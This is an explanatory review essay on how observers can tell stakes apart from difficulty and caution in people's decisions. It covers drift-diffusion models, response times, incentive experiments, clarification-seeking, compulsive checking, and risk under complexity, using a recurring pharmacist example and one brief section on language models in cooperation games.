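People can often put more or less effort into checking. Someone might hold a prescription up to the light or lean in to read a label, to see it better. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such behavior. The observer sees only how a person moves, not what the person sees, believes or tries to do.

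One of their tests uses a dark room with a light on one side. A simulated walker has to end up at a target away from the light, but sees its own position less clearly the farther it is from the light:

perceived position = true position + σ × distance from light × random error

Here σ measures how badly the walker sees in the dark. If σ is 0.2, the typical error is 1 at a distance of 5 from the light and 0.2 at a distance of 1. One glance from the nearer point is as accurate as the average of 25 independent glances from the farther one, because averaging 25 glances cuts the error to a fifth. The walker can therefore do better by going to the light first and then to the target.

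The walker tries to keep this total as low as possible:

cost = (final distance from target)² + sum over steps of [½ × effort² + c × (distance from light)²]

The constant c measures how much the walker likes being near the light for its own sake. A walker may go to the light because they see badly (high σ) or because they like being there (high c). Similarly, a pharmacist may read labels twice out of doubt or out of habit.

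For any candidate values of σ, c and the target, the program:

1. works out how the walker would move, given any belief about its own position;
2. works out how each blurred glance would change that belief;
3. uses the path so far to estimate what the walker is likely to believe now;
4. calculates how probable the walker's next step is.

It repeats the last two steps along the whole path, then adjusts the candidate values to make the path more probable.

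The general shape of the path is weak evidence of the walker's motive. In the simulations, walkers who accounted for their own poor sight went to the light even when they had no preference for it, and adding a preference changed their routes very little. The walker's errors are better evidence. A walker who sees badly will drift off course in the dark and correct this near the light, whereas one who sees well and likes the light will make few errors anywhere.

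Straub and colleagues first simulated 100 walks by a walker who saw badly and had no preference for the light. Their program inferred values close to the true ones. A standard program that did not model what the walker could see inferred that the walker liked the side of the room with the light.

The results were less clear-cut in a broader test across 100 combinations of values, with 50 walks for each. The two programs estimated the liking for the light about equally well, and the standard one was better at finding the target. The new program estimated σ fairly accurately, which the standard one failed to do at all. It is therefore better at measuring how hard it is for someone to see, but the test doesn't show that it is generally better at measuring what they like.

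The dark room also leaves out stakes. A walker might go to the light because ending up exactly on the target matters a great deal, but the formula fixes the weight of the final distance at 1 for every walker. Another test comes closer to separating stakes from difficulty. In it, a simulated arm reaches for a target, and the program has to estimate how clearly the arm's owner can see, how unsteady the arm is, how much effort counts relative to missing the target, and how much the owner minds arriving too fast. The program's typical error was 11 percent, compared with 93 percent for the standard program. In a similar test with a simulated person walking to a target, the errors were 31 and 199 percent.

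This is possible because the observer sees how far off target people end up, which is evidence of how well they can see. How hard they work to reduce those errors then shows how much the errors matter to them, relative to the effort. In the earlier examples, the observer saw only whether the pharmacists checked and what they would pay to do so. To make the same inference about them, the observer would also need a record of their errors.

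The method assumes that people know how badly they see, because it uses the same σ for the size of their errors and for how much they trust their eyes. An overconfident walker who sees badly would skip the trip to the light and miss the target, much like a walker who doesn't care where they end up. The observer must also know where the light falls, which kinds of cost matter, and that people act almost as well as they can.

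The calculations treat every belief as a single best guess with a margin of error. A pharmacist who can't tell whether a scrawled dose is 10 or 100 has two guesses and gives no weight to 55. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate for such beliefs. They also warn that adding more unknowns could make the answer ambiguous. All their subjects were simulated, including those in the two tasks modeled on human movement.

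### How people interpret a slow decision

People make this kind of inference about each other all the time, using the speed of choices as well as the choices themselves. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (Vael Gates, Frederick Callaway, Mark Ho and Thomas Griffiths, 2021) compared human observers with a program that combines Bayes' rule with a standard model of decision time. Like the program, the observers inferred that someone who chose quickly had a stronger preference for the chosen item. The observers could also use the speed of earlier choices to predict what the person would choose from a new pair.

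When the researchers described the decision-maker as cautious or careless, observers took this into account. This was reasonable because a slow choice is better evidence of a near tie between the options when the person is careless than when they are cautious. In ordinary life, observers have to guess how cautious someone is without such a description.

In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) studied people who watched others make decisions that revealed their social preferences. A choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly, which decision time can help indicate. The researchers varied whether observers had information about choices and about speed, and found that speed was enough to learn something about the other person's preferences. Both studies show that people draw these inferences, but not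 that slowness reliably indicates a weak preference outside the laboratory.

### People who are still learning what they like

All the programs so far assume that people know what they want. But someone new to films may need to watch a few thrillers and a few comedies to find out which they prefer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn from watching such a person. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

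The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that over time their average reward approaches what they would have earned by always making the best choice. The observer can then find the person's favorite option almost as quickly as the person does, by guessing that it is their latest choice. But the observer may never learn anything else about their preferences. A viewer who watches only thrillers may dislike every other kind of film or enjoy them all equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to tell such cases apart.

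The observer can learn more if the person applies the Boltzmann formula to estimates of each option's value that become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the person makes each choice and works back from the frequencies to the values.

Suppose β is 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to a certain viewer. At first the viewer doesn't know this and splits 100 evenings equally between them, just as someone with no preference would. The viewer then learns the true values and chooses thrillers 73 percent of the time. After 1,000 evenings, thrillers make up 70.7 percent of the record, which implies a difference in value of 0.88. After 10,000 evenings the estimate rises to 0.98, because the first 100 evenings are a smaller share of the record.

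This method assumes that the observer knows β, that the person tries every option, and that the person's estimates settle on fixed values. It doesn't help with people who have no settled preference to discover, such as those with the latent indecision described earlier. The results are mathematical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test them on real or simulated people. They also point out that the Boltzmann formula does not model how people explore or learn.

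### Language models as subjects

Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play games about contributing to a common good or managing a shared resource. A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner's payoff, fail to plan ahead, or discount later benefits. The researchers estimated these factors together.

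The researchers removed two sources of ambiguity in advance. They told each model exactly how its partner would behave, so its expectations about the partner were not another unknown. They also made the sizes of the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1, because otherwise a model with stronger preferences would look the same as one that chose more consistently.

Estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly. But the inferred preferences varied from game to game. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.88 in one game, 0.99 in another and 0.42 in the third. The instructions are not a reliable check on these estimates, since a model may not follow them. Abels and colleagues also say that joint estimation "does not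 establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making.

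## Response times as a measure of difficulty and caution

An observer can measure how long a person takes over each choice, as well as how often they pick each option. Since the 1970s, psychologists have combined choices and response times to estimate how hard a decision is for someone and how cautious they are about it. The method works well for simple laboratory tasks, but it doesn't measure stakes directly, because people can be cautious for reasons other than high stakes.

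### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose a pharmacist has to decide whether a scrawled figure is 10 or 100. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, keeps a running total. The total starts at 0, midway between two boundaries. At +a the pharmacist settles on the correct reading, and at −a on the wrong one. In each short stretch of time:

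change in evidence = v × length of time + random noise

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct option. The boundary, a, is how much evidence the pharmacist requires, so it measures caution. Researchers often set the size of the noise to 1, as in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), to fix the scale of the other two numbers. The model then predicts:

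accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as va grows. Here are two pharmacists who are equally slow:

| Pharmacist | Drift rate (v) | Boundary (a) | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 seconds | 88% |
| Cautious | 1 | 3.06 | 3.05 seconds | 99.8% |

The struggling pharmacist finds the figure hard to read. The cautious one reads it twice as well but demands more evidence. An observer couldn't tell them apart from response times alone, but one who also knows their accuracy can work out how quickly each gains evidence (v) and how much each demands (a). The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals 2va. For the struggling pharmacist it is 2, so va is 1. Dividing the mean time by tanh(1), which is 0.76, gives an a/v of 4. Since both numbers are positive, a is 2 and v is 0.5.

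*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives a shortcut for computing v/a, which equals the average choice divided by the average time if a correct choice counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. For the struggling pharmacist, this is 0.76 / 3.05, or 0.25.

The distinction matters to a hospital that wants faster work. If the cautious pharmacist lowered the boundary to 2, decisions would take 1.9 seconds and 98 percent would still be correct. The struggling pharmacist would need 7.7 seconds to be that accurate, and would benefit more from a clearer prescription than from a lower boundary.

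Recorded times also include time not spent weighing evidence, such as time spent finding the figure on the page or pressing a button. Psychologists call this non-decision time. If 1 of the struggling pharmacist's 3.05 seconds was spent finding the figure, v would be 0.61 and a would be 1.64. An observer who ignored that second would overestimate both the difficulty and the caution. People may also start closer to one boundary, for example because most figures they see are 10s, and the full model allows for this too.

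The model also helps explain the rationality parameter, β, in the Boltzmann model. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) sets the drift rate to c times the difference in value between the options, where c is a scaling factor. We can think of c as how clearly the person sees the difference. The logarithm of the odds is then 2 × a × c × the difference in value, so β equals 2ac. A person may have a high β because they are cautious (high a) or because they see the difference clearly (high c). Response times let an observer work out a, but the observer still can't separate c from the difference in value, because the two are multiplied together.

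### When choices and times are enough

The two formulas assume that the boundaries stay put during a decision. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, proved that choices and times together identify the drift rate and the boundary even if the boundary moves. Let p(t) be the share of decisions made at time t that favor the more popular option. The "choice imbalance" at that time is:

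I(t) = (2p(t) − 1) × log(p(t) / (1 − p(t)))

It is zero when choices split evenly and grows as they become one-sided. The drift rate and the boundary are then:

v = √(average imbalance / (2 × mean time))

a(t) = log(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) / (2v)

For the struggling pharmacist, the imbalance is 0.76 × 2, or 1.52, at every moment. Dividing that by 6.1 and taking the square root gives 0.5 for v, and the second formula gives 2 for a, as before.

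The formulas give a drift rate and boundary for almost any data, so an observer needs to test these values by calculating the distribution of response times they predict and comparing it with the actual distribution. If the two match, these are the only values that can explain the data. A mismatch rules out every version of this model.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer needs the full distribution of choices and times. Averages alone always fit a fixed boundary, even if accuracy changes with time.
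- The drift rate must not be zero. If it is, choices split evenly at every moment and contain no information about the boundary. Whether times alone could reveal a moving boundary was still an open problem when the paper appeared.
- Non-decision time must be constant. Fudenberg and colleagues conjecture that if it varies, an observer can't separate it from the boundary without further assumptions.
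- The results are unique only for a given noise level. Doubling the drift rate, the boundary and the noise together changes nothing an observer can see.

The method also needs a lot of data, and few pharmacists read the same unclear handwriting often enough to supply it. In simulations with 1,000 decisions, estimates of the drift rate were precise, but estimates of a flexible boundary varied widely. One flexible version of the test rejected a correct model 11 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

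### Why people stop deliberating over close options

A fixed boundary is best for someone who knows how much better the right option is but not which option that is. The pharmacist with the scrawled figure knows the size of the difference, since mistaking 10 for 100 is a tenfold error however long the decision takes. Often people don't know the size of the difference either. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) worked out when people who know neither should stop deliberating and choose, assuming each unit of time carries the same penalty.

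Suppose a pharmacist is choosing between two suppliers and at first expects them to be equally good, give or take. With simple values for the initial uncertainty and the noise, the pharmacist's best estimate of the difference between them is:

estimated difference = evidence / (1 + hours spent)

If the evidence favors one supplier by 2 after one hour, the estimated difference is 1. If the total is still 2 after nine hours, the estimate is 0.2. A large difference would probably have produced a larger total by then, so the suppliers are probably about equally good and little is at stake. Further evidence is also less likely to change the pharmacist's mind, because each extra hour is a smaller share of the time spent.

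For both reasons, the pharmacist should accept weaker evidence as time passes. If each hour reduces the payoff by 0.05, the best boundary is approximately 10 / (1 + hours spent), which is 5 after one hour and 1 after nine. With evidence of 2, the pharmacist should keep looking after one hour and stop after nine. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best boundary eventually falls to zero, but not that it falls at every moment.

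Long deliberation therefore suggests that the person initially thought a lot might be at stake, and that they probably think less is at stake by the time they choose.

A falling boundary also makes slow decisions less accurate. With a drift rate of 0.5, decisions are correct 88 percent of the time when the boundary is 2 and 73 percent of the time when it has fallen to 1. With a fixed boundary, fast and slow decisions would be equally accurate. Many experiments have found that slower choices are less accurate, which fits the falling boundary better.

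The height of the boundary depends on more than stakes. People should spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same, because houses usually differ more in value. They should also spend longer if delay matters less to them. In this model, caring twice as much about the result has exactly the same effect as halving the penalty for delay. A cautious pharmacist may be afraid of errors or may have no other customers waiting. If the penalty for delay can change during a decision, almost any pattern of choices and response times is optimal for some pattern of penalties. To infer stakes from caution, an observer has to know how much delay matters to the person.

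### A blinded test

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested whether experts can recover ease and caution from real data. Twenty psychology students watched clouds of dots and judged whether they were moving left or right. In easy trials 20 percent of the dots moved together, and in hard trials 10 percent did. In some blocks, the students were supposed to be accurate and the computer pointed out their errors. In others, they were supposed to be fast and it told them when they took longer than 0.8 seconds. Both changes had clear effects:

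| Task | Told to be fast | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.49 seconds, 85% correct | 0.63 seconds, 95% correct |
| Hard | 0.52 seconds, 75% correct | 0.75 seconds, 86% correct |

Students were about as accurate when they hurried through easy trials as when they took care on hard ones. An observer who saw only their accuracy could barely distinguish the two conditions, though they differed in both difficulty and caution.

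The researchers made 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions, and gave them to 17 teams of experts without saying how the conditions differed. For each data set, the teams had to say whether ease, caution, bias toward one answer and non-decision time had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The researchers created bias by making one direction twice as common. On average, the teams were right 71 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

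The teams were more accurate about caution than about ease, with 86 percent of their individual answers right about caution and 71 percent about ease. The ten teams that used a drift-diffusion model were right 96 percent of the time about caution and 81 percent about ease. Five teams used the linear ballistic accumulator, a rival model in which evidence for each option builds up separately at a steady rate and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. They were right 66 percent of the time about caution and 56 percent about ease. The other two teams used no formal model.

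Some of the data sets directly tested whether teams could tell ease from caution:

- When only ease changed, 13 of the 17 teams said that ease had changed and caution had not.
- When only the instructions changed, 7 teams said that caution had changed and ease had not. Another 7 said that both had changed, and 3 said that only ease had.
- When one condition was easy and hurried and the other was hard and careful, 8 teams got both changes right. All 8 used a drift-diffusion model.

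When the instructions called for accuracy, teams with drift-diffusion models tended to infer wrongly that non-decision time had gone up as well as caution, while teams with the rival model tended to infer mistakenly that the task had become easier. More elaborate methods were no better than simple ones. The best score, 84 percent, came from one team's simple drift-diffusion model, fitted using averages and variances.

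Some of these answers may have been right, because people who are trying to be accurate may also concentrate harder, which would make the task easier for them. Dutilh and colleagues rescored the answers on this assumption, leaving out three data sets that became hard to score, and the average rose from 75 to about 78 percent. (Their text gives 85 percent, but the scores they list for individual teams average 78.) Instructions to be accurate might instead lengthen non-decision time, perhaps because people check that they are pressing the right button. Under that assumption, the drift-diffusion teams scored higher than they did originally and the rival model scored lower. The data can't show which assumption is correct.

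In *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could track changes in difficulty and caution as they happened. Fourteen people judged whether patches contained more blue or more orange pixels. The difficulty changed every 8 or 16 trials, and the instructions switched between speed and accuracy every 48 trials. The model was given only the choices and response times, but its drift rate estimates closely followed the changes in difficulty, and its boundary estimates followed the instructions.

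### Whether instructions change only caution

Researchers who use instructions to change caution usually assume that the drift rate stays the same. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* describes a long debate over this assumption and lists several studies that found effects on the drift rate or on non-decision time.

Two studies support the assumption, at least for the drift rate. In *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, instructions to be accurate raised the boundary and non-decision time, but the evidence was about 14 to 1 against any effect on the drift rate. The separation was even cleaner in *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing*, where listeners had a higher drift rate when sentences were plausible and a higher boundary when the instructions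 called for accuracy. A model with only these two effects did better than a fuller one.

Other studies found that people told to be accurate also gathered better evidence. *Vision for the blind* reanalyzed Dutilh and colleagues' dots experiment, allowing for changes in the quality of the evidence during a trial, and still found a higher drift rate under instructions to be accurate. The paper suggests that people who hurry pay less attention to detail and so form a less precise picture of the dots. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, instructions to be accurate raised the boundary throughout training but raised the drift rate only at the start. Caution may therefore be easier to separate from difficulty after practice.

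The effect can also go the other way. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* (Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, 2015) reports that when people were told to be accurate in a memory test, the estimated boundary rose from 0.08 to 0.17, but the estimated drift rate fell from 0.08 to 0.05. These figures use a different scale from the pharmacists'. An observer taking the estimates at face value would conclude that asking for accuracy had made the items harder to remember.

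Instructions to be accurate raised the estimated boundary in all five of these studies that measured it. An increase in the boundary is therefore good evidence that someone has become more cautious. A change in the drift rate is weaker evidence that the task has become easier or harder, because the person may be trying harder. A pharmacist who learns that a drug is dangerous may read the label more attentively, and the effect of the higher stakes will then look partly like the effect of an easier task. The same could happen when experimenters pay people for correct answers, and payment also affects how long people spend.

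### Choices with no correct answer

Dutilh and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew which way the dots were moving. When someone chooses between two snacks or two suppliers, the observer usually can't do this, because they don't know which option is better by that person's values. Researchers often ask people to rate the options first and count a choice as correct if it matches the ratings. If there are no ratings, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki suggest treating the option the person picks more often as the correct one.

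In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues fit the model without ratings, estimating boundaries, drift rates and the values people place on options directly from choices and response times. But these are values as the person perceives them. Suppose the pharmacist has seen one supplier's glossy brochure but not its record of late deliveries. The pharmacist will choose that supplier quickly and consistently, so the fitted drift rate will be high. The observer will learn that the choice felt easy, but not that the pharmacist would regret it.

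Most people also make a given choice only once or a few times, which is far too few to estimate how accurately they make it. An observer can pool different choices by assuming that the drift rate depends on the options' features in a simple way, such as a weighted sum of price and delivery speed, but the estimates then depend on that assumption.

### Two causes of a low drift rate

Even unlimited data cannot separate the size of a difference from how easy it is to see, because the drift rate combines the two. Suppose the drift rate is c times the difference in value, and two pharmacists each have a boundary of 2. One is choosing between brands of bandage that differ in value by 1, and sees the difference clearly (c = 0.5). The other is choosing between readings of a scrawled dose that differ in value by 10, but can barely see which is right (c = 0.05). Both have a drift rate of 0.5, so they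 will be right 88 percent of the time and have the same distribution of response times, with an average of 3.05 seconds. An observer could not tell from these data that the second pharmacist has ten times as much at stake.

If one of two medical answers contains a mistake that readers can't see, the drift rate is zero, as it is for two equally good answers. With a boundary of 2, readers take 4 seconds on average in both cases, so response times don't help a program that learns a reward function tell the two cases apart.

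Comparing several options can partly test whether the drift rate reflects only differences in value. If it does, the rate for A over B plus the rate for B over C should equal the rate for A over C. If the first two are 0.3 and 0.4 but the third is 0.5 instead of 0.7, something other than value must be affecting the drift rate, perhaps the difficulty of comparing A and C. However, the rates can add up even if nobody has noticed a serious flaw in C, because people will overvalue C in every comparison.

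A more direct test is to make the difference easier to see. If typing out the scrawled prescription raises c from 0.05 to 0.5, the drift rate will rise from 0.5 to 5. Clearer packaging for the bandages will change little, because the pharmacist could already see how similar they were. The equivalent test for the medical answers is to point out the mistake to readers, which requires someone to find it first.

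## Experiments that vary stakes and uncertainty separately

Typing out a scrawled prescription makes it less difficult to read without changing the harm an error would do. If an experimenter types out a random half of all prescriptions, any consistent difference in how pharmacists treat the two halves must come from the change in difficulty. Fining pharmacists for errors on a random half would show the effect of stakes in the same way. This is the most direct test because the experimenter knows which factor changed and doesn't have to infer it from a model of the pharmacist's mind.

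The random choice matters. When nurses chose for themselves which doses to double-check, those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Varying both factors in one experiment also tests the checking rule itself. Suppose the chance of an error is 0.1 or 0.2 and the loss is 20 or 100. The most a pharmacist should pay for a perfect check is then:

| Chance of an error | Loss of 20 | Loss of 100 |
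|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 |

Doubling the chance of an error adds 2 to the price when the loss is small and 10 when it is large. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. If doubt and danger each make people check more but their effects simply add up, people aren't following the rule. (The result depends on the scale. The logarithms of these four prices show no interaction.)

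### Slowing down

Higher stakes slow people down when the problem stays the same. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong in known ways. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In others, students had to judge how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive mammogram, or choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

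Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of another type with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers assigned the bonuses at random, by session.

| Task | Time, small bonus | Time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
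|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Medical or accident risk, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Medical or accident risk, in counts of people or cars | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colors | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| Cards with drinks and ages | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

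Only the improvement on the first task was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. The large bonus made them slower, but the number influenced them just as much. Across all six tasks, response times rose by about 40 percent. Students took about as long with no bonus as with the small one, although this comparison is weaker because the questions without a bonus always came first.

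The extra time did little to improve accuracy. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent another minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require looking at them the right way, which people can't easily do just by trying harder. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who gains no useful evidence can raise their boundary and take longer without becoming more accurate. A group of 68 economics researchers and students was more optimistic about money, predicting on average that the large bonus would improve performance by about 25 percent over the small one.

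The students were also confident, rating their certainty at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for the card tasks and the puzzles. By the checking rule, someone who thinks an error is unlikely has little reason to take more care, even if the loss would be large. This may be why a hundredfold rise in the bonus had only a modest effect on time, although the researchers couldn't separate this explanation from others, such as a strong dislike of mental effort.

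These results are a problem for anyone who uses the Boltzmann model to infer stakes from choices. On the task with drinks and ages, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer was 0.36 with the small bonus and 0.48 with the large one. An observer who treated each answer as a choice between right and wrong and kept β fixed would conclude that the stakes had risen by about a third, even though the bonus was a hundred times larger. If the stakes did rise a hundredfold, β must have fallen to about a seventy-fifth of its value with the small bonus.

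Response times would mislead an observer less, but they depended more on the type of question than on the size of the bonus. With the small bonus, students spent 3.5 times as long on the risk question with counts as on the cards with drinks and ages, though some of the difference was reading time. An observer who ranked these decisions by response time would mostly be ranking them by question type rather than by stakes.

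People may give the most time to the decisions that matter least, because near-equal options are hard to tell apart. Suppose a few more seconds would raise the chance of picking the better of two snacks from 50 to 60 percent when the better one is worth 10 cents more, and from 90 to 95 percent when it is worth $2 more. The extra time would gain an average of 1 cent in the hard choice and 10 cents in the easy one.

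*Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud and colleagues, 2016) found that people spent too long on choices with little to gain, even when incentives favored spending the time elsewhere. Cutting people off when they took too long improved how they used their time. Chabris and colleagues, by contrast, explained slow choices between close options as a sensible use of time. Response times alone can't show whether the extra time was worthwhile. The cutoff is better evidence because it changed how long people took and showed they could do better.

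The two experiments are consistent with each other. In Nairobi, people took longer to answer the same questions when the bonus was larger. In the other experiment, harder choices had lower stakes, and people still took longer on them.

### Asking for clarification

Asking a question is often an easy way to check. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain, when acting has a large downside, or especially when both are true.

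In the first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as one in which a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks it has. The bar had four or eight drinks, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was equally likely to want either kind, or almost certain to want one particular kind, depending on the version. Participants could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

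With eight drinks, people asked more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted. With four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and uncertain people more often listed everything instead. The value of information predicts this kind of interaction.

The researchers explain it with expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In their model, an answer that covers only the kind the customer wants is worth 1, and one that covers only the other kind is worth 0. A full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of its length. Let ε be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind. Someone who lists only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε, and someone who lists everything has a regret of δ. The best answer without asking therefore has an expected regret equal to the smaller of ε and δ. The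 model's average estimates of ε and δ give these values:

| Number of drinks | Customer's wishes fairly clear (ε = 0.17) | Customer's wishes unclear (ε = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Four (δ = 0.11) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Eight (δ = 0.32) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

With four drinks, the bartender can always list everything for a penalty of 0.11, so knowing what the customer wants is never worth more than that. With eight, a full list is tedious enough for the uncertainty to matter. The model fitted the answers significantly worse when it ignored either the penalty for a full list or the uncertainty.

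However, this experiment didn't vary stakes as the checking rule defines them, because listing the wrong drinks was equally bad in every condition. It varied how burdensome the safe option was, as if a pharmacist could always avoid an error by making three phone calls and the experimenter changed the length of the calls.

The second experiment did vary how much harm a mistake would do. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm. In a higher-stakes scenario, the person might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The 118 participants included in the analysis rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to do various things.

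Some uncertainty made people much more likely to ask, raising the average rating for asking by 20 points. Increasing the uncertainty from two possible cabinets to three made no further difference, even though it raised the chance of a random guess being wrong from one in two to two in three. Higher stakes raised the rating by about 4 points.

There was little sign of the predicted interaction. Introducing uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21.2 points when the stakes were high and by 18.6 points when they were low. The margins of error mostly overlap (16 to 27 points and 13 to 24). If ratings rose in proportion to the value of the answer, and breaking down the wrong door were only twice as bad as opening the wrong cabinet, the first increase should have been about twice the second. But ratings may not rise proportionally, since the slider has a maximum and people may already think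 that asking is obviously right.

The ratings for acting at once are harder to interpret. The paper reports that some uncertainty lowered them by 25 points when the stakes were high and by 46 when they were low, the reverse of the prediction. But it gives the overall drop as 26 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of those two figures.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that both experiments support the tradeoff between uncertainty and stakes. The evidence that each factor matters is good, but neither experiment clearly shows that uncertainty matters more when an error would do more harm. The researchers fitted their model only to the first experiment, partly because the tedium of a long list and the damage to a door have no obvious common scale. Participants also only imagined the scenarios, so they faced no real risk of damage.

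### Compulsive checking

Compulsive checking is the most common ritual among people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). An observer might attribute it to an exaggerated fear of harm (stakes) or to distrust of one's own eyes and memory (difficulty).

Banca, Vestergaard and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence accumulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, varied both uncertainty and monetary incentives in tests of visual judgment. They concluded that OCD patients form decisions differently from other people, and that the difference depends on how uncertain the task is. The level of uncertainty affected both how much evidence patients required and the quality of the evidence they gathered. Patients also responded to monetary rewards for speed.

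Paying people for speed makes delay more expensive but doesn't make errors less serious. A pharmacist who stops rechecking when paid by the prescription may fear errors as much as ever. The patients' response shows that their caution could change, but it doesn't show whether they had a greater fear of error to begin with.

The same ambiguity appears in *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*. Young patients gathered more information before deciding than other young people did, and won more points as a result. In the best-fitting model, they gathered more because doing so had a lower subjective cost for them. But according to the paper, this cost has meaning only in relation to the possible outcomes, so the patients may have minded waiting less or minded errors more.

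Other evidence favors difficulty. *Accumulation of evidence during decision making in OCD patients* found that patients were slower than other people on hard trials but not on easy ones, because they used the evidence less efficiently. Strauss, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Check?*, combined laboratory studies of checking and found that the gap between patients and other people was similar in threatening and neutral conditions. If an exaggerated sense of danger were the main cause, a threat should widen the gap. Patients also checked more than others on tasks that relied on their senses but not on reasoning tasks, which fits distrust of the senses. (A laboratory threat may of course be too mild to matter much.)

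Doubt doesn't always lead to more checking, though. In *Manipulating levels of uncertainty in a decision-making task for obsessive compulsive disorder* (Ganesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), 65 patients and 45 other people drew beads until they were ready to decide. In the easier version of the task, with beads in a ratio of 85 to 15, the patients drew fewer beads than the others but felt less certain of their decisions.

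Checking can also create doubt. In one common experiment, people repeatedly check a virtual gas stove and then describe what they remember. *OCD-like checking in the lab* combined 28 such experiments with 1,662 participants and found that repeated checking made people much less confident in their memories and made those memories much less vivid and detailed. A pharmacist who has checked a dose five times may feel unsure because of the checks, and an observer who asks about confidence only afterwards would wrongly conclude that the doubt caused the checking.

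### Risk aversion without risk

People also hedge by paying to avoid a gamble. Someone who pays $4 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $25 pays more than the expected loss of $2.50. They may dislike risk, or give small chances too much weight. They may also find it hard to work out what the gamble is worth.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, such as 10 that each contained a loss of $25 and 90 that were empty. In the "lottery" version, the outcome was the content of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, it was the total of all the boxes divided by 100, here a certain loss of $2.50, so paying $4 to avoid it would be a mistake.

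In lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also pay too much to avoid small chances of a loss and too little to avoid large ones. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, explains both patterns with the assumption that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

The 184 people in Oprea's main experiment made the same errors with mirrors, where there were no probabilities to misjudge. The pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, was about 80 percent as strong in mirrors. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14 percent of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.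 Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a response to complexity.

If so, an observer who sees someone overpay for protection can't assume that the person fears the loss. But this conclusion depends on whether participants understood that mirrors contained no risk.

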